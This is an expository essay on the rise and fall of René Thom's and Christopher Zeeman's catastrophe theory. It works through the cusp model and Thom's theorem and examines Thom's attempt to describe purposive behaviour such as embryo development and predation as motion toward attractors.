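# Catastrophe theory's rise and backlash as a precedent for formalizing purposive behavior

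## What was catastrophe theory, and what happened to it?

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways a system can jump from one stable state to another as the conditions around it change smoothly. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s. In the 1970s he and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied it to growing embryos, heartbeats, frightened dogs, stock-market crashes and prison riots, and for a few years it was famous. From 1977, other mathematicians attacked many of these applications as empty or wrong, and most fields dropped the theory. The underlying mathematics remained sound, since the critics had mostly objected to how it was applied.

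Much of what Thom and Zeeman tried to explain was purposive behavior, meaning behavior that looks directed at some outcome, such as an animal attacking or fleeing. They described it as movement toward a stable state.

### A marble in a bowl

A marble released on the inside wall of a bowl of thick oil creeps down to the bottom and stays there, wherever on the wall it started. The oil keeps the marble from overshooting, so its position alone determines what it does next. The marble's state space is the set of all positions it can be in. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, which is a state (or, in other systems, a set of states) that the system approaches from all nearby starting points. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here is the whole bowl. The marble's height serves as a potential function, a quantity that always decreases as the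 system moves, so its local minima are the stable states.

In a 1991 interview, available in English in Ferment Magazine, Thom compared multiple basins to river catchments. Water poured out on the Langres plateau in France may end up in the Saône, the Meuse or the Marne, and it takes an extremely precise map to tell which. Away from the watersheds, prediction is easy because one needs to know only the basin, not the path.

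We can replace the bowl with a trough that has two dips and a ridge between them. The marble starts in the left dip, and the trough tilts slowly to the right. The tilt is a control parameter, a slowly varying outside condition that changes the shape of the potential. As the tilt increases, the left dip gets shallower and the marble shifts a little. At a certain angle, the left dip and the ridge merge and disappear, and the marble rolls into the right dip. Such a change in the number or kind of attractors is called a bifurcation. Tilting the trough back to that angle does not return the marble to the left dip, because the right dip still holds it. The marble returns only at a quite different tilt, where the right dip disappears, and this lag is called hysteresis.

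Thom called the jump a "catastrophe". He used the word for any abrupt boundary, including the edge of a table, without implying disaster.

Zeeman devised a toy that demonstrates the same point with real forces. A wheel turns freely on a board, and two elastics pull on one point of its rim. A pin holds the far end of one elastic, and the experimenter slowly moves the free end of the other around the board. The state is the angle of the wheel, the potential is the energy in the elastics, and the control parameters are the two coordinates of the experimenter's hand. The American Mathematical Society (2000) describes a version about a meter high, with the critical curve drawn on it in chalk. While the hand stays outside the small region enclosed by the curve, the wheel follows it smoothly. Inside the region, the wheel has two possible resting angles. It stays at one until the hand crosses the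 part of the curve where that angle stops being stable, then swings suddenly to the other. The machine is about the most favorable case for the theory, since the energy is real and anyone can measure the angle and the controls with school instruments.

### From Whitney to Thom

The economist J. Barkley Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, traces the formal study of bifurcations to Henri Poincaré's work on differential equations in the 1880s. The more direct source of catastrophe theory is a 1955 paper by the American mathematician Hassler Whitney. Whitney studied maps from one smooth surface to another, which are roughly like pressing a loose cloth flat on a table. At some points, called singularities, such a map has no smooth local inverse. Whitney showed that only two kinds of singularity, the fold and the cusp, persist under every small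 disturbance of the map. A fold is a line along which the cloth doubles back, and a cusp is a point where two fold lines meet and end.

If you plot the marble's resting positions above every setting of the controls, you get a surface. Where the surface folds over, a resting position disappears and the marble has to jump. Rosser calls Whitney the real inventor of catastrophe theory, but that seems too generous, since Whitney was classifying maps and Thom was the one who proposed modeling embryos or anything else this way.

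Thom (1923–2002) was already eminent. In 1958 he won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under forty, for founding cobordism theory, which groups shapes that can jointly form the boundary of a shape one dimension higher. According to *René Thom, catastrophe theorist, in the spotlight* (2023), he did not think he deserved it. In the 1960s he moved from Strasbourg to the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris, where he had few teaching duties.

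Thom said in the Ferment Magazine interview that he turned to applications out of discouragement. Mathematics was becoming more algebraic, he disliked algebra, and he could no longer follow the theories that others were building on his work. At Strasbourg he borrowed a spherical mirror, a prism and another optical instrument from a physicist and began to study caustics, the bright curves that lamplight forms on black coffee in a shiny bowl. Some had singularities that he had not expected, and he needed two or three years to understand why. They occur because light rays obey a variational principle (roughly, light takes the quickest path). Systems that minimize something have characteristic singularities, and catastrophe theory is the study of those singularities.

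The historians Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico (2002), in *Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos*, date a preliminary version of Thom's classification to 1956, when he warned readers that he did not guarantee its exactness. Over the next decade it grew into a list of seven "elementary catastrophes", and by the end of the 1960s John Mather had supplied formal proofs. *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, a short paper by Tim Poston and Alexander Woodcock, summarizes the result. If a system settles at a local minimum of a potential, and at most four control parameters shape that potential, then its sudden jumps can take only seven forms, leaving aside any form that an arbitrarily small change in the potentials would destroy. Whitney's fold and cusp are the first two.

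Thom had meanwhile moved on to biology. From the embryologist C. H. Waddington he took the idea of a "chreod", a path of development to which an embryo tends to return after a disturbance, and in 1966 he presented a theory of how living things acquire their shapes. He published the full program in 1972 as *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis*, which he had mostly written by 1968. Structural stability means that a model keeps its qualitative behavior when its equations change slightly, and morphogenesis is the emergence of form. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico call the book a manifesto. Thom offered its qualitative models as aids to understanding, not prediction, and left out the organisms' molecules and genes. In 1991 he called the theory's independence from any particular material both its cardinal merit and its greatest scandal.

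### Zeeman and the boom

Thom's manuscript circulated for several years before it came out, and its most enthusiastic reader was Zeeman (1925–2016). *Sir Erik Christopher Zeeman FRS*, by the mathematician Ian Stewart (2016), outlines his career. He served in the Royal Air Force, took a doctorate in topology at Cambridge, and around 1960 answered a long-standing question about unknotting spheres in five-dimensional space. He also proved a theorem that led to the Poincaré conjecture for dimensions five and up, a result that John Stallings reached independently. He then founded the mathematics department at the new University of Warwick. According to a legend he never denied, the first people he invited all declined, and he wrote back to each that it was a pity, as the others had all accepted.

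Around 1970 Zeeman put his other research aside to work on Thom's ideas, and he changed them in a way that Thom thought audacious. Thom's control parameters had been position in the embryo and time. Zeeman let them be any inputs to any system, including one whose insides nobody could examine. This extended the theory from embryos to panic in dogs, airplane hijackers and the stock market, but it gave up the advantage of using parameters that anyone can measure. Researchers had to decide what to count as a dog's fear or a prison's tension.

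Publicity for catastrophe theory probably peaked with Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), published in Scientific American that April. The editors introduced the theory as a method for describing things that change "by fits and starts" and had long resisted mathematics. The article's main example was a dog that is both enraged and afraid. Zeeman wrote that when the rage and fear are roughly equal, the dog is likely to either attack or submit, and neutral behavior is the least likely of all.

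By then the theory had spread beyond the universities. Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014) mentions a 1976 Jean-Luc Godard film that Thom inspired, and Salvador Dalí took up the elementary catastrophes in his last paintings. A popular account from the National Academies describes Thom's book as a best-seller that many buyers never opened. The theory's name surely helped it spread. Rosser credits Zeeman with coining the full phrase "catastrophe theory", while Stewart credits the media.

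### The attack and the decline

The best-known critics were the mathematicians Héctor Sussmann and Raphael Zahler. Sussmann knew the subject well, having written a 42-page paper on it, *Catastrophe theory* (1975), for the philosophy journal *Synthese*. In 1977 he and Zahler attacked the applications in *Nature*, and the journalist Gina Kolata reported in *Science*, under a headline about the emperor's new clothes, that other experts had doubts too. In 1978 Sussmann and Zahler published a longer paper, and Stephen Smale published a review of Zeeman's collected papers that Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico call "devastating". Smale's review must have hurt more than most, because he was a Fields medalist himself, his work on dynamical systems had developed alongside Thom's, and his group at Berkeley was in close contact with both Warwick and Thom's institute.

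The critics accused Thom's followers of claiming too much, ignoring what specialists already knew, and refusing to let experiments constrain their models. Defenders answered in *Nature* and *Science* within the year, and at greater length in *Behavioral Science* in 1980 and 1981. One satire portrayed the two critics as Fussbudget and Snarler.

None of this saved the theory's reputation. Rosser found in 2003 that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned catastrophe theory for a decade, and that at least one economist was using its mathematics without the name. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico quote Thom as saying, "Sociologically speaking, it can be said that the theory is a shipwreck," though he added that his ideas had still gained ground. The two historians agree, and cite the physicist David Ruelle, Thom's colleague, who adopted his style of modeling in an influential account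 of turbulence. Unlike most catastrophe theorists, Ruelle derived a prediction that experimenters could test.

Stewart, who was Zeeman's colleague and co-wrote a textbook on the theory, goes further, arguing that the critics mostly mistook a simplified media version for the theory itself. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Smale was reviewing Zeeman's own papers and Sussmann had published on the technical theory before he attacked its uses. Stewart is more convincing when he says that the mathematics is still used in many applied fields, under the name of singularity theory. A few of the models of behavior did much better in later tests than others.

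### The fate of cybernetics

When the first criticisms appeared in 1977, Thom worried that his theory could "have the same fate as cybernetics", according to Rosser, who draws on Aubin's *From catastrophe to chaos* (2001).

Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It too had offered a mathematical account of purpose. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behavior is behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. The idea spread from engineering into physiology, psychology and the social sciences. By the 1970s cybernetics had lost most of its standing as a science in its own right, although control engineers went on using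 its mathematics. Thom's fear proved well founded. The science writer John Horgan later put cybernetics and catastrophe theory, along with chaos and complexity, on a list of intellectual fads he called "the four C's". Rosser accepts the grouping, because all four use the mathematics of nonlinear dynamical systems, but rejects the insult.

Catastrophe theory was in one respect more open to criticism than explanations by feedback, because explaining behavior by attractors does not commit the author to a mechanism. A feedback explanation requires one part that registers the difference between the current state and the goal, and another that acts on it. One can open a thermostat and look for these parts, but a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl without them.

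Philosophers call a system goal-directed if it acts to bring about or keep a certain outcome across varied circumstances. A commuter who finds the usual road closed and takes another to the office is goal-directed. The marble also reaches the same place from many starting points, but it isn't acting to get there. Thom and Zeeman used the mathematics of the marble for cases that look more like the commuter, and some recent definitions of optimization, including Alex Flint's, do something similar. What can go wrong when someone describes purposive behavior as motion toward an attractor?

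## What does Thom's theorem prove, and what does it assume?

Thom's theorem concerns smooth potentials and the places where their minima appear or vanish. It doesn't prove that an animal or a market has such a potential, so anyone who applies the theorem to either has to supply the potential, or at least a reason to believe one exists. The cusp, which Zeeman found the most productive of the seven forms, is simple enough to work out by hand.

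### The cusp by hand

Take a system with one state variable u, such as the marble's position in the trough, and two control parameters, a and b. Let its potential be

V(u) = u⁴/4 + au²/2 + bu

and let the state move downhill at a speed equal to the slope, so that du/dt = −dV/du. The system rests where the slope is zero, which means where

u³ + au + b = 0.

Except in borderline cases, a cubic equation like this has either one real solution or three. With one solution, the potential has a single dip. With three, it has two dips with a ridge between them, so two stable states are possible under the same conditions. Scientists call this behavior bimodal.

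The border between the two cases lies where a dip and the ridge merge. At that point the curvature of V is zero as well as its slope, so 3u² + a = 0. This gives a = −3u², and putting that into the equilibrium equation gives b = 2u³. Eliminating u leaves

4a³ + 27b² = 0.

Plotted with a and b as axes, this curve has two branches that meet at the origin in a sharp point, which gives the cusp its name. There are two stable states between the branches, where 4a³ + 27b² is negative, and only one outside them.

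Now hold a at −3, start with the system in its upper stable state, and slowly raise b from zero.

| b | Upper stable state | Ridge | Lower stable state | Height of ridge above upper state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.35 | −1.88 | 0.78 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 0.81 | −1.99 | 0.02 |
| 2 | merges with ridge at 1 | merges with upper state at 1 | −2 | 0 |

For most of the way the state changes only slightly. At b = 2 the equation factors into (u − 1)²(u + 2) = 0. The upper state vanishes at u = 1, and the system falls to the only equilibrium left, u = −2. If b then decreases, the system stays in the lower state until b = −2, where that state vanishes at u = −1 and the system jumps to u = 2. Between b = −2 and b = 2, the system's state depends on its history as well as on b, an effect called hysteresis.

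In practice, the system never comes to rest on the ridge. At b = 1 the ridge is at about 0.35. A state that starts at 0.36 increases to 1.53, and one that starts at 0.34 decreases to −1.88, so the ridge is the boundary between the two basins of attraction. Zeeman drew the equilibria as a pleated surface above the control plane and called its middle sheet inaccessible.

Zeeman calls b the normal factor, since it pushes the state up or down, and −a the splitting factor, since it determines whether two stable states can coexist. Raising the splitting factor also produces divergence, in which a difference in b that hardly mattered at first leads to opposite states without a jump. For example, when a = 3, there is only one stable state whatever b is, and the system rests at about 0.03 if b is −0.1 and about −0.03 if b is 0.1. If a then falls to −3 while b stays fixed, the first state moves to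 about 1.75 and the second to about −1.75.

### Why there are only seven forms

All this came from one formula, and someone else could have chosen a different one. Thom showed that the choice of formula hardly matters close to a point where equilibria merge.

The reason, roughly, comes from counting coincidences. At any equilibrium the slope of the potential is zero. At a fold, where a dip and a ridge merge, the curvature must be zero too, and an experimenter can expect to find such a point by varying a single control. At the tip of the cusp the third derivative must also be zero, which takes a second control. Each further coincidence takes another control. A potential may contain more coincidences than it has controls, but then a slight change in the potential will remove some of them.

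A similar count explains why the number of state variables doesn't matter. A system with many state variables might have a potential that is flat in several directions. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Thom catastrophes*, flatness in c directions requires at least c(c + 1)/2 coincidences. Two flat directions require three and three require six, so four controls can't normally produce more than two. The potential curves in the ordinary way in all the other directions, so one can ignore them. Casti (1974), in *Catastrophe Theory and the Problem of Stellar Collapse*, stressed how useful this was, since a system's jumps would have a simple geometry even if its state space had "inconceivably high dimension". That appealed to people who wanted to model embryos and brains.

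*Elementary Catastrophe Theory* (Michor, 1985) credits the proof of Thom's theorem to Mather, Bernard Malgrange and others. The theorem applies to smooth potentials with any number of state variables and at most four controls. If such a potential is generic, then near any equilibrium it is equivalent, up to sign, either to a potential with no catastrophe or to one of seven forms, in which u and w are state variables and a, b, c and d are controls.

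| Name | Controls | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | u³ + au |
| Cusp | 2 | u⁴ + au² + bu |
| Swallowtail | 3 | u⁵ + au³ + bu² + cu |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | u³ + w³ + auw + bu + cw |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | u³ − uw² + a(u² + w²) + bu + cw |
| Butterfly | 4 | u⁶ + au⁴ + bu³ + cu² + du |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | u²w + w⁴ + au² + bw² + cu + dw |

Thom's list has seven forms because he assumed four controls, with the four dimensions of space and time in mind. With five controls the list grows to eleven forms, and with six or more it becomes infinite, at least for systems with three or more state variables.

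Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, calls two potentials "equivalent" if a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse makes them match, except for an added term that depends only on the controls. The new controls may depend only on the old controls, while the new state variable may depend on both the old state and the old controls. Such a change can stretch the control plane like a rubber sheet, but cannot tear or crease it.

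Stretching preserves the number of equilibria, which of them are stable, and the sharp point where the two branches meet, but not the value b = 2, the symmetry between the jump down and the jump up, or how fast anything happens. The theorem therefore makes no numerical predictions by itself. Also, a and b may not be quantities that anyone has measured. If an engineer controls temperature and pressure, the splitting factor might be some mixture of the two, which the engineer has to find.

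The theorem also classifies potentials only up to sign, so the cusp potential may be inverted, with its minima turned into maxima. Between the two branches of the cusp, the inverted potential has one stable state with an unstable state on each side, so there is no bimodality.

### What the proof takes for granted

Casti pointed out that someone applying the theory doesn't need to know the potential, which in most cases would be far too complicated to find. They only need to assume that a potential exists and that the system locally minimizes it. This is probably the theory's largest assumption. A system with a single state variable always has a potential, because one can add up the slope along the line, but most systems with two or more variables have none. For example, predator and prey populations that rise and fall in turn eventually return to where they started. A potential would have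 to decrease all the way around that loop, so it couldn't return to its starting value.

In parts of physics, a known law gives the potential. *Morphologies of caustics studied by catastrophe charged-particle optics* (2025), for example, applies the theory to beams of charged particles, where optics provides the function to differentiate. Without such a law, the modeler has to justify the potential. Jeffrey (2023), in *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs*, instead looks for Thom's forms in systems of equations that don't come from a potential.

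The theorem also requires the system to settle at a point. Without a potential, a system may instead settle into a repeating cycle or into bounded, chaotic motion that never repeats. In a Hopf bifurcation, a resting state loses its stability as one control varies and gives way to a small, steady oscillation. This is as typical as the fold among systems in general, but it is not on Thom's list. Thom had hoped to base a much more general theory on structural stability. A survey of his career, *René Thom* (2022), quotes his later admission that newly discovered instabilities of attractors had shown this hope to be false, or at least that the notion of structural stability needed considerable weakening.

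Thom's theorem applies only to generic potentials. Any potential can be approximated as closely as one likes by a generic one, and a generic potential stays generic under small changes. This condition excludes the cusp potential with b fixed at zero, where the resting state at u = 0 splits evenly into two, one on each side, as a falls through zero. With only one control, Thom's list contains only the fold. The even split is missing because it requires b to be exactly zero. With a constant push of b = 0.01, the state slides smoothly into the lower branch, and the upper stable state appears separately, when a reaches about −0.09.

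Poston and Woodcock, in *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, compare ignoring such cases to ignoring the possibility of balancing a pin on its point. That is fair for a cardboard device, since no one can build it perfectly. But physical laws sometimes make a symmetry exact, and then the even split does occur. *Catastrophe Theory for Γ-invariant Unfoldings with Applications to Quantum Many-body Theory* (2024) develops a separate classification for families with such a symmetry.

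The result is also local. It describes the potential near one equilibrium and one setting of the controls, with no general guarantee of how far from that point the description holds. The potential may have another minimum far away in the state space, and two cusps may share a control plane. Casti had to join two copies of the cusp surface to include white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes in his model of collapsing stars.

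Finally, the state must settle quickly compared with the controls. In the worked case, suppose that b rises from 0 to 3 and returns to 0 within a tenth of a time unit. The controls leave the two-state region, whose edge is at b = 2, and come back. The state never moves faster than three units per unit of time, so it drops from 1.73 to no lower than 1.43, stays in the upper basin and climbs back without jumping. Settling also slows near the edge, where its speed matters most. At b = 0 a small disturbance shrinks to little more than a third of its size in a sixth of a time unit, but with b held at 2.01, just past the edge, the system takes about 18 time units to pass u = 1 and fall.

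One also needs a rule for which dip the system occupies. Dubois and Dufour (1974), in *La théorie des catastrophes. I. La machine à catastrophes*, distinguish two. Under "perfect delay", the system stays in its dip until the dip disappears, which produces the jumps at b = 2 and b = −2. Under the Maxwell convention, it always takes the lowest dip, as in phase transitions such as boiling. With a = −3, it would then jump at b = 0 whether b was rising or falling, so there would be no hysteresis.

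Which rule fits depends largely on how much random disturbance there is. At b = 1.9 the ridge is only 0.02 above the upper state, so a small disturbance would push the system over it before b reached 2. The classification covers the shape of the potential, but choosing the rule requires knowledge of the particular system.

### Zeeman's machine

All these assumptions hold, at least approximately, for the toy that Zeeman built to illustrate his lectures. According to *Elastica catastrophe machine* (2020), anyone can make one at home from two rubber bands, a cardboard disk and three drawing pins. Friction stops the disk from swinging back and forth, so it comes to rest where the energy in the bands is at a minimum, and the person operating it can move their hand as slowly as they like.

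Dubois and Dufour worked out a version in which the bands join 1 unit from the pivot, the fixed pin is 3 units from the pivot, and each band is 1 unit long when slack. They used Hooke's law, so the energy in a band grows with the square of its extension. When the hand is on the center line, opposite the fixed pin and at a distance z from the pivot, one possible resting position has the join pointing straight at the fixed pin. For bands of unit stiffness, the curvature of the energy at that position is 3/2 − z²/(1 + z). The curvature is positive when the hand is close, so the position is stable, and it falls to zero at z ≈ 2.19. Beyond that distance, the energy has a local maximum at the old resting position and a minimum on either side. Near this point, the hand's distance therefore acts as the splitting factor and its sideways movement as the normal factor, and one can calculate both.

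To show that this is a cusp, Dubois and Dufour expanded the energy in powers of the angle and discarded the terms above the fourth power. They then proved, over several pages, that a smooth change of coordinates carries the true jump curve onto 4a³ + 27b² = 0, so the discarded terms do not affect its shape.

Real rubber doesn't obey Hooke's law exactly, and Robbin admits to having no good formulas for the energy in the elastics. But two energy formulas are equivalent if one can be gradually deformed into the other and every formula along the way is generic. An experimenter can therefore rely on finding the cusp without having measured the rubber.

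The machine also shows what "local" means. The standard cusp's two-state region extends forever, but the machine's is a closed diamond with four points. On the center line, with the lengths above, the diamond runs from z ≈ 2.19 to z ≈ 3.63, and at each of these two points a pair of dips merges into one. The points at the sides are upside-down cusps, where two ridges close in on a single dip. Other experimenters have produced the butterfly by replacing the fixed band with two identical bands, pinned symmetrically. The machine has also been used to demonstrate chaotic motion, which is impossible when the hand moves slowly and the disk settles to a minimum of energy.

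### Two states without a cusp

With the machine, one derives the cusp from a known energy. People modeling behavior often went the other way, inferring a cusp from observed jumps or two-peaked (bimodal) data. In *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman wrote that from the bimodality of a dog's behavior at some control points "we can deduce the shape of the entire surface", which is false if taken literally.

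In a group of a thousand systems, half could follow du/dt = −(u − 2) and half du/dt = −(u + 2). Each system has only one attractor, at 2 or at −2, and no change in the controls will make it jump. A graph of all thousand resting states still shows two tall peaks with nothing between them, because the investigator has mixed two kinds of system. Neither kind has a catastrophe for Thom's theorem to classify.

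Jumps and hysteresis in a single system don't settle the matter either. Take the cusp potential again, but let the two controls be b and c, with a equal to −(3 + c²):

V(u) = u⁴/4 − (3 + c²)u²/2 + bu.

When c is 0, the system jumps at b = 2 and b = −2, as before. When c is 3, it jumps at b = 16 and b = −16. For every value of c, the system has two stable states around b = 0, sudden jumps, hysteresis and an inaccessible middle. But a is never above −3, so the two branches never meet and the control plane has no cusp point. Every singularity in this family is a fold. The potential is smooth and generic, so Thom's theorem applies to it.

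Thom proved that if a generic potential with two controls has a singularity, then near it the potential looks like a fold or a cusp. Two stable states and a jump between them are not enough to infer a cusp from behavior. Zeeman did assume more about the dog, namely that its behavior changes smoothly when it feels only rage or only fear. Much better evidence would be a smooth route from one stable state to the other, around the tip of the two-state region. Such a route is easy to find on the rubber-band machine. If one moves the free end around the corner of the diamond nearest the disk, instead of straight across the diamond, the disk turns gradually from one position to the other.

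## How did Thom describe purpose with attractors?

Thom's main subject was the embryo. Nobody could write down an energy for it, as Zeeman could for his elastic bands. Thom wanted to explain how living things reach a goal without supposing that the goal pulls them toward it. He started from Waddington's picture.

### Waddington's valleys

In the early 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each grew into a small but complete larva. Driesch eventually concluded that a non-physical agency was guiding the embryo. Waddington wanted to explain development without such an agency. In *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957) he drew a ball at the top of a sloping landscape whose valleys branch on the way down. The ball represents a part of the embryo, its descent represents development, and the ends of the valleys represent finished tissues such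 as muscle or nerve. If the ball is pushed slightly up the side of its valley, it rolls back and continues down. A harder push near a fork may send it into another valley, which means that part of the embryo becomes a different tissue.

Each valley is a chreod, a name Waddington made from the Greek words for "necessary" and "path". Homeostasis is the return to a fixed state, as when human body temperature goes back to about 37°C after a chill. A growing embryo has no fixed state to return to, so Waddington called its return to a chreod homeorhesis.

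A small model shows the difference precisely. Let p be the distance along the valley and q the distance up its side, with time in days, and suppose that dp/dt = 1 and dq/dt = −2q. If a disturbance sets q to 1, then q falls to 0.14 within a day and the embryo is nearly back on its path. But if the disturbance also sets p back by half a day, the embryo never makes up the delay and reaches the same form half a day late. Children who grow unusually fast after an illness until they rejoin their old growth curve return to a timetable as well as a path, which requires some further mechanism.

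To describe the valleys mathematically, Thom represented a cell's state by the concentrations of its many chemicals and supposed that these settle to an attractor. The control parameters are the cell's position in the embryo and the time. Neighboring cells usually have nearly the same attractor, so a valley is a continuous family of attractors. Where one attractor disappears, the cells on one side of a line switch to another, and a boundary forms between two tissues. In this account, the goal of development is a moving attractor, so the embryo doesn't need a representation of the adult.

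In a passage on *the independence of the substrate*, Thom conceded that a purely geometrical theory of this kind "might seem difficult to believe", especially to experimentalists. He credited the idea to D'Arcy Thompson's *On Growth and Form*, whose geometry he thought naive. Waddington was sympathetic. According to Porte's *Bibliographie des œuvres de René Thom*, Waddington edited the volume that included Thom's 1966 paper and letters between the two men, and he wrote the foreword to the English translation of Thom's book.

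Mathematicians tended to come to the book from another direction. John Guckenheimer, who worked on bifurcations himself, reviewed the French edition in 1973 for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. The works he cited deal with classical mechanics, waves, electrical circuits and Zeeman's equations for the heartbeat, along with one paper by Thom on language. None is by an embryologist. In most of those fields a mathematician starts from known equations, and Thom had none for the embryo. (Biologists have since fitted landscapes like Waddington's to data on real cells.)

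### Finality

"Finality" is the traditional philosophical term for being directed toward an end. In *Finality in Biology*, a passage from the English edition of his book, Thom (1975) began with leaves that turn toward the light. A biologist can explain the mechanism by isolating the hormone responsible. When asked why the process happens to benefit the plant, the biologist appeals to natural selection, an answer Thom called "lazy and entirely unverifiable".

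Thom took his alternative from mechanics, drawing on a remark by John von Neumann. Physicists can calculate a ball's flight moment by moment from the force acting on it. They can also consider every path the ball might take between two points in a given time and find the one for which a total called the action is smallest (or at least doesn't change when the path is altered slightly). The second method sounds purposive, as if the ball were economizing, but the two are mathematically equivalent. Thom proposed that every process by which an organism develops or regulates itself likewise has both a deterministic and a "finalistic" description.

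For the second description, Thom first changed the object of study from the individual to the continuous form that links parents to descendants. He wrote that for each adaptation one can "probably" find a function S that measures the local complexity of the biological state. Between a parent at some age and its descendant at the same age, the lineage evolves to minimize the overall complexity, and the goal is the minimum of S. The goal doesn't act on any one leaf, since Thom thought the tendency toward it was too weak to prevent random fluctuations and expected it to appear only in their long-run sum. He accepted natural selection as one cause of the tendency and added internal Lamarckian mechanisms, by which an organism's life influences what it passes on.

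S is too easy to find. For example, the system du/dt = u moves away from zero faster and faster and has no attractor. Given its starting point, its path minimizes the total of (du/dt − u)² over time, because that total is zero on the actual path and positive on any other. The same method works for any system of this type, so minimizing some quantity does not distinguish a leaf from a runaway process. In mechanics, the variational principle has content because physicists can write down the action before they see the path, but Thom gave no way to calculate S for a leaf.

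### The hungry predator

Thom's most detailed account of purpose concerns predation. He used "regulation" for the activities by which an organism keeps itself going. A cat eats, sleeps and eats again, so regulation maintains a cycle rather than a resting state. Thom modeled the eating part of the cycle with a cusp. The state variable describes the predator's nervous system, which has two stable states, one corresponding to the predator itself and the other to its prey. He held that a hungry predator *is* its prey, in the sense that the prey's form has captured the predator's internal state.

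This follows from the smooth route around the tip of the cusp, although it sounds mystical. The table below uses illustrative numbers to trace a circle of radius 3 in the control plane, with the same potential as before, u⁴/4 + au²/2 + bu. Positive u represents the predator and negative u the prey.

| Stage | a | b | State of the animal | Other stable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | −3 | 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
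| Capture | −2.56 | −1.57 | 1.85 | disappears at −0.92 |
| Digestion | 0 | −3 | 1.44 | none |
| Sleep | 3 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Hunger | 0 | 3 | −1.44 | none |
| Sight of prey | −2.56 | 1.57 | −1.85 | appears at 0.92 |

During the chase, both states exist. At capture, the prey state vanishes, leaving only the predator state. The controls then move around the tip, and the remaining state changes smoothly from predator to prey. By the time the animal is hungry again, the prey state is the only one it has. When it sees a real mouse, a separate predator state becomes available, and the animal jumps to that state and gives chase.

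The goal in this account is the prey state, which exists inside the predator before any mouse is in sight. This addresses an old problem about purpose, how a future meal can affect what the cat does now, because the cause is a present state with the same form as the future object.

But Thom had to add the last jump himself, because nothing in the cusp makes the animal leave the prey state when it enters the two-state region. Under perfect delay it would remain in the prey state until the capture, and under the Maxwell convention it would switch halfway through the chase. The model also leaves out how the cat reaches the mouse. The cat's internal state can settle on "mouse", but the cat still needs eyes and muscles to close the distance. Dubois and Sabatier (1999), in *For a Naturalist Approach to Anticipation*, built on Thom's cusp and described predation as an attraction of the predator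 toward the prey. They added a second level of control, in which the animal attends only to the target while the details of the movement stay at the edge of its attention.

As evidence, Thom mentioned hunters who dance in the skin of their prey before setting out. He also mentioned the wormlike lures of some predators, which he thought were hard to explain unless the predator inherits some model of its victim's mind. The lures are weak evidence, because predators whose bodies happened to look more like worms would have eaten better and left more offspring whether or not they carried any such model.

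In *Semiophysics*, published in French in 1988, Thom extended the scheme to signs. He called a form "salient" if it merely stands out, like a flash or the sound of a bell, and "pregnant" if it matters biologically, like food or a mate. Pregnance spreads from one form to another. When Pavlov's dog hears a bell at every meal, the bell takes on some of the meat's pregnance, then loses it if the meat stops coming. An animal can therefore acquire new goals, but Thom described the spreading in words and gave no equation for its speed. Tsatsanis (2012), in *On René Thom's Significance for Mathematics and Philosophy*, calls semiophysics a program to geometrize thought and language. Thom traced the sentence "the cat eats the mouse" to the same cusp, because the subject survives the event and the object may not.

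### Understanding without prediction

Thom did not expect any of this to yield numbers. In Thom and Noël's *To Predict is not to Explain* (2010), the English edition of the 1991 interview, he called catastrophe theory an "interpretive scheme" and admitted that its practical rewards had been meager. He distinguished understanding from acting with the example of a man who climbs onto his roof to watch a flood rise, who may understand his situation perfectly and be unable to do anything about it. Solving for Pattern recounts that when critics complained that the theory offered only metaphors, Thom took it as a compliment, because he wanted a theory of analogy.

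Zeeman wanted more from catastrophe theory than Thom did, hoping for models that experimenters could test and eventually make quantitative. Thom doubted that this was possible where the modeler has no equations and has to guess the dynamics behind an observed form. Their exchange, a survey by Thom, a reply by Zeeman and Thom's answer, appeared in 1975 in the proceedings of a 1974 symposium at Warwick.

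Thom and Zeeman even differed over the purpose of Zeeman's dog model. Thom told Noël that it was fundamentally qualitative and not meant to measure hostility. But in his magazine article, Zeeman had cited Konrad Lorenz's proposal that one can gauge a dog's rage by how far it opens its mouth and its fear by how far it flattens its ears. Thom also remarked that once Zeeman had explicit equations for the nerve impulse, the catastrophe model was no longer needed. On that view, catastrophe theory can never be credited with a numerical success, because any model that achieves one no longer needs the theory.

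The philosopher Alain Boutot (1993) defended Thom's position at length in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*. He granted that the theory's practical results were limited but argued that one should also judge it by its philosophical implications. He saw in it the beginning of a science more concerned with "understanding reality than with acting on it".

Boutot is right that a science need not be useful. Astronomers study the collapse of distant stars, though nobody can do anything about it. But an astronomer's account of a star can be wrong, and a theory defended for the understanding it gives must also be able to be wrong. Thom admitted that he had hoped for too much from structural stability, but that was a failure of mathematics, and it's much harder to say what a cat or a plant could do to prove him wrong.

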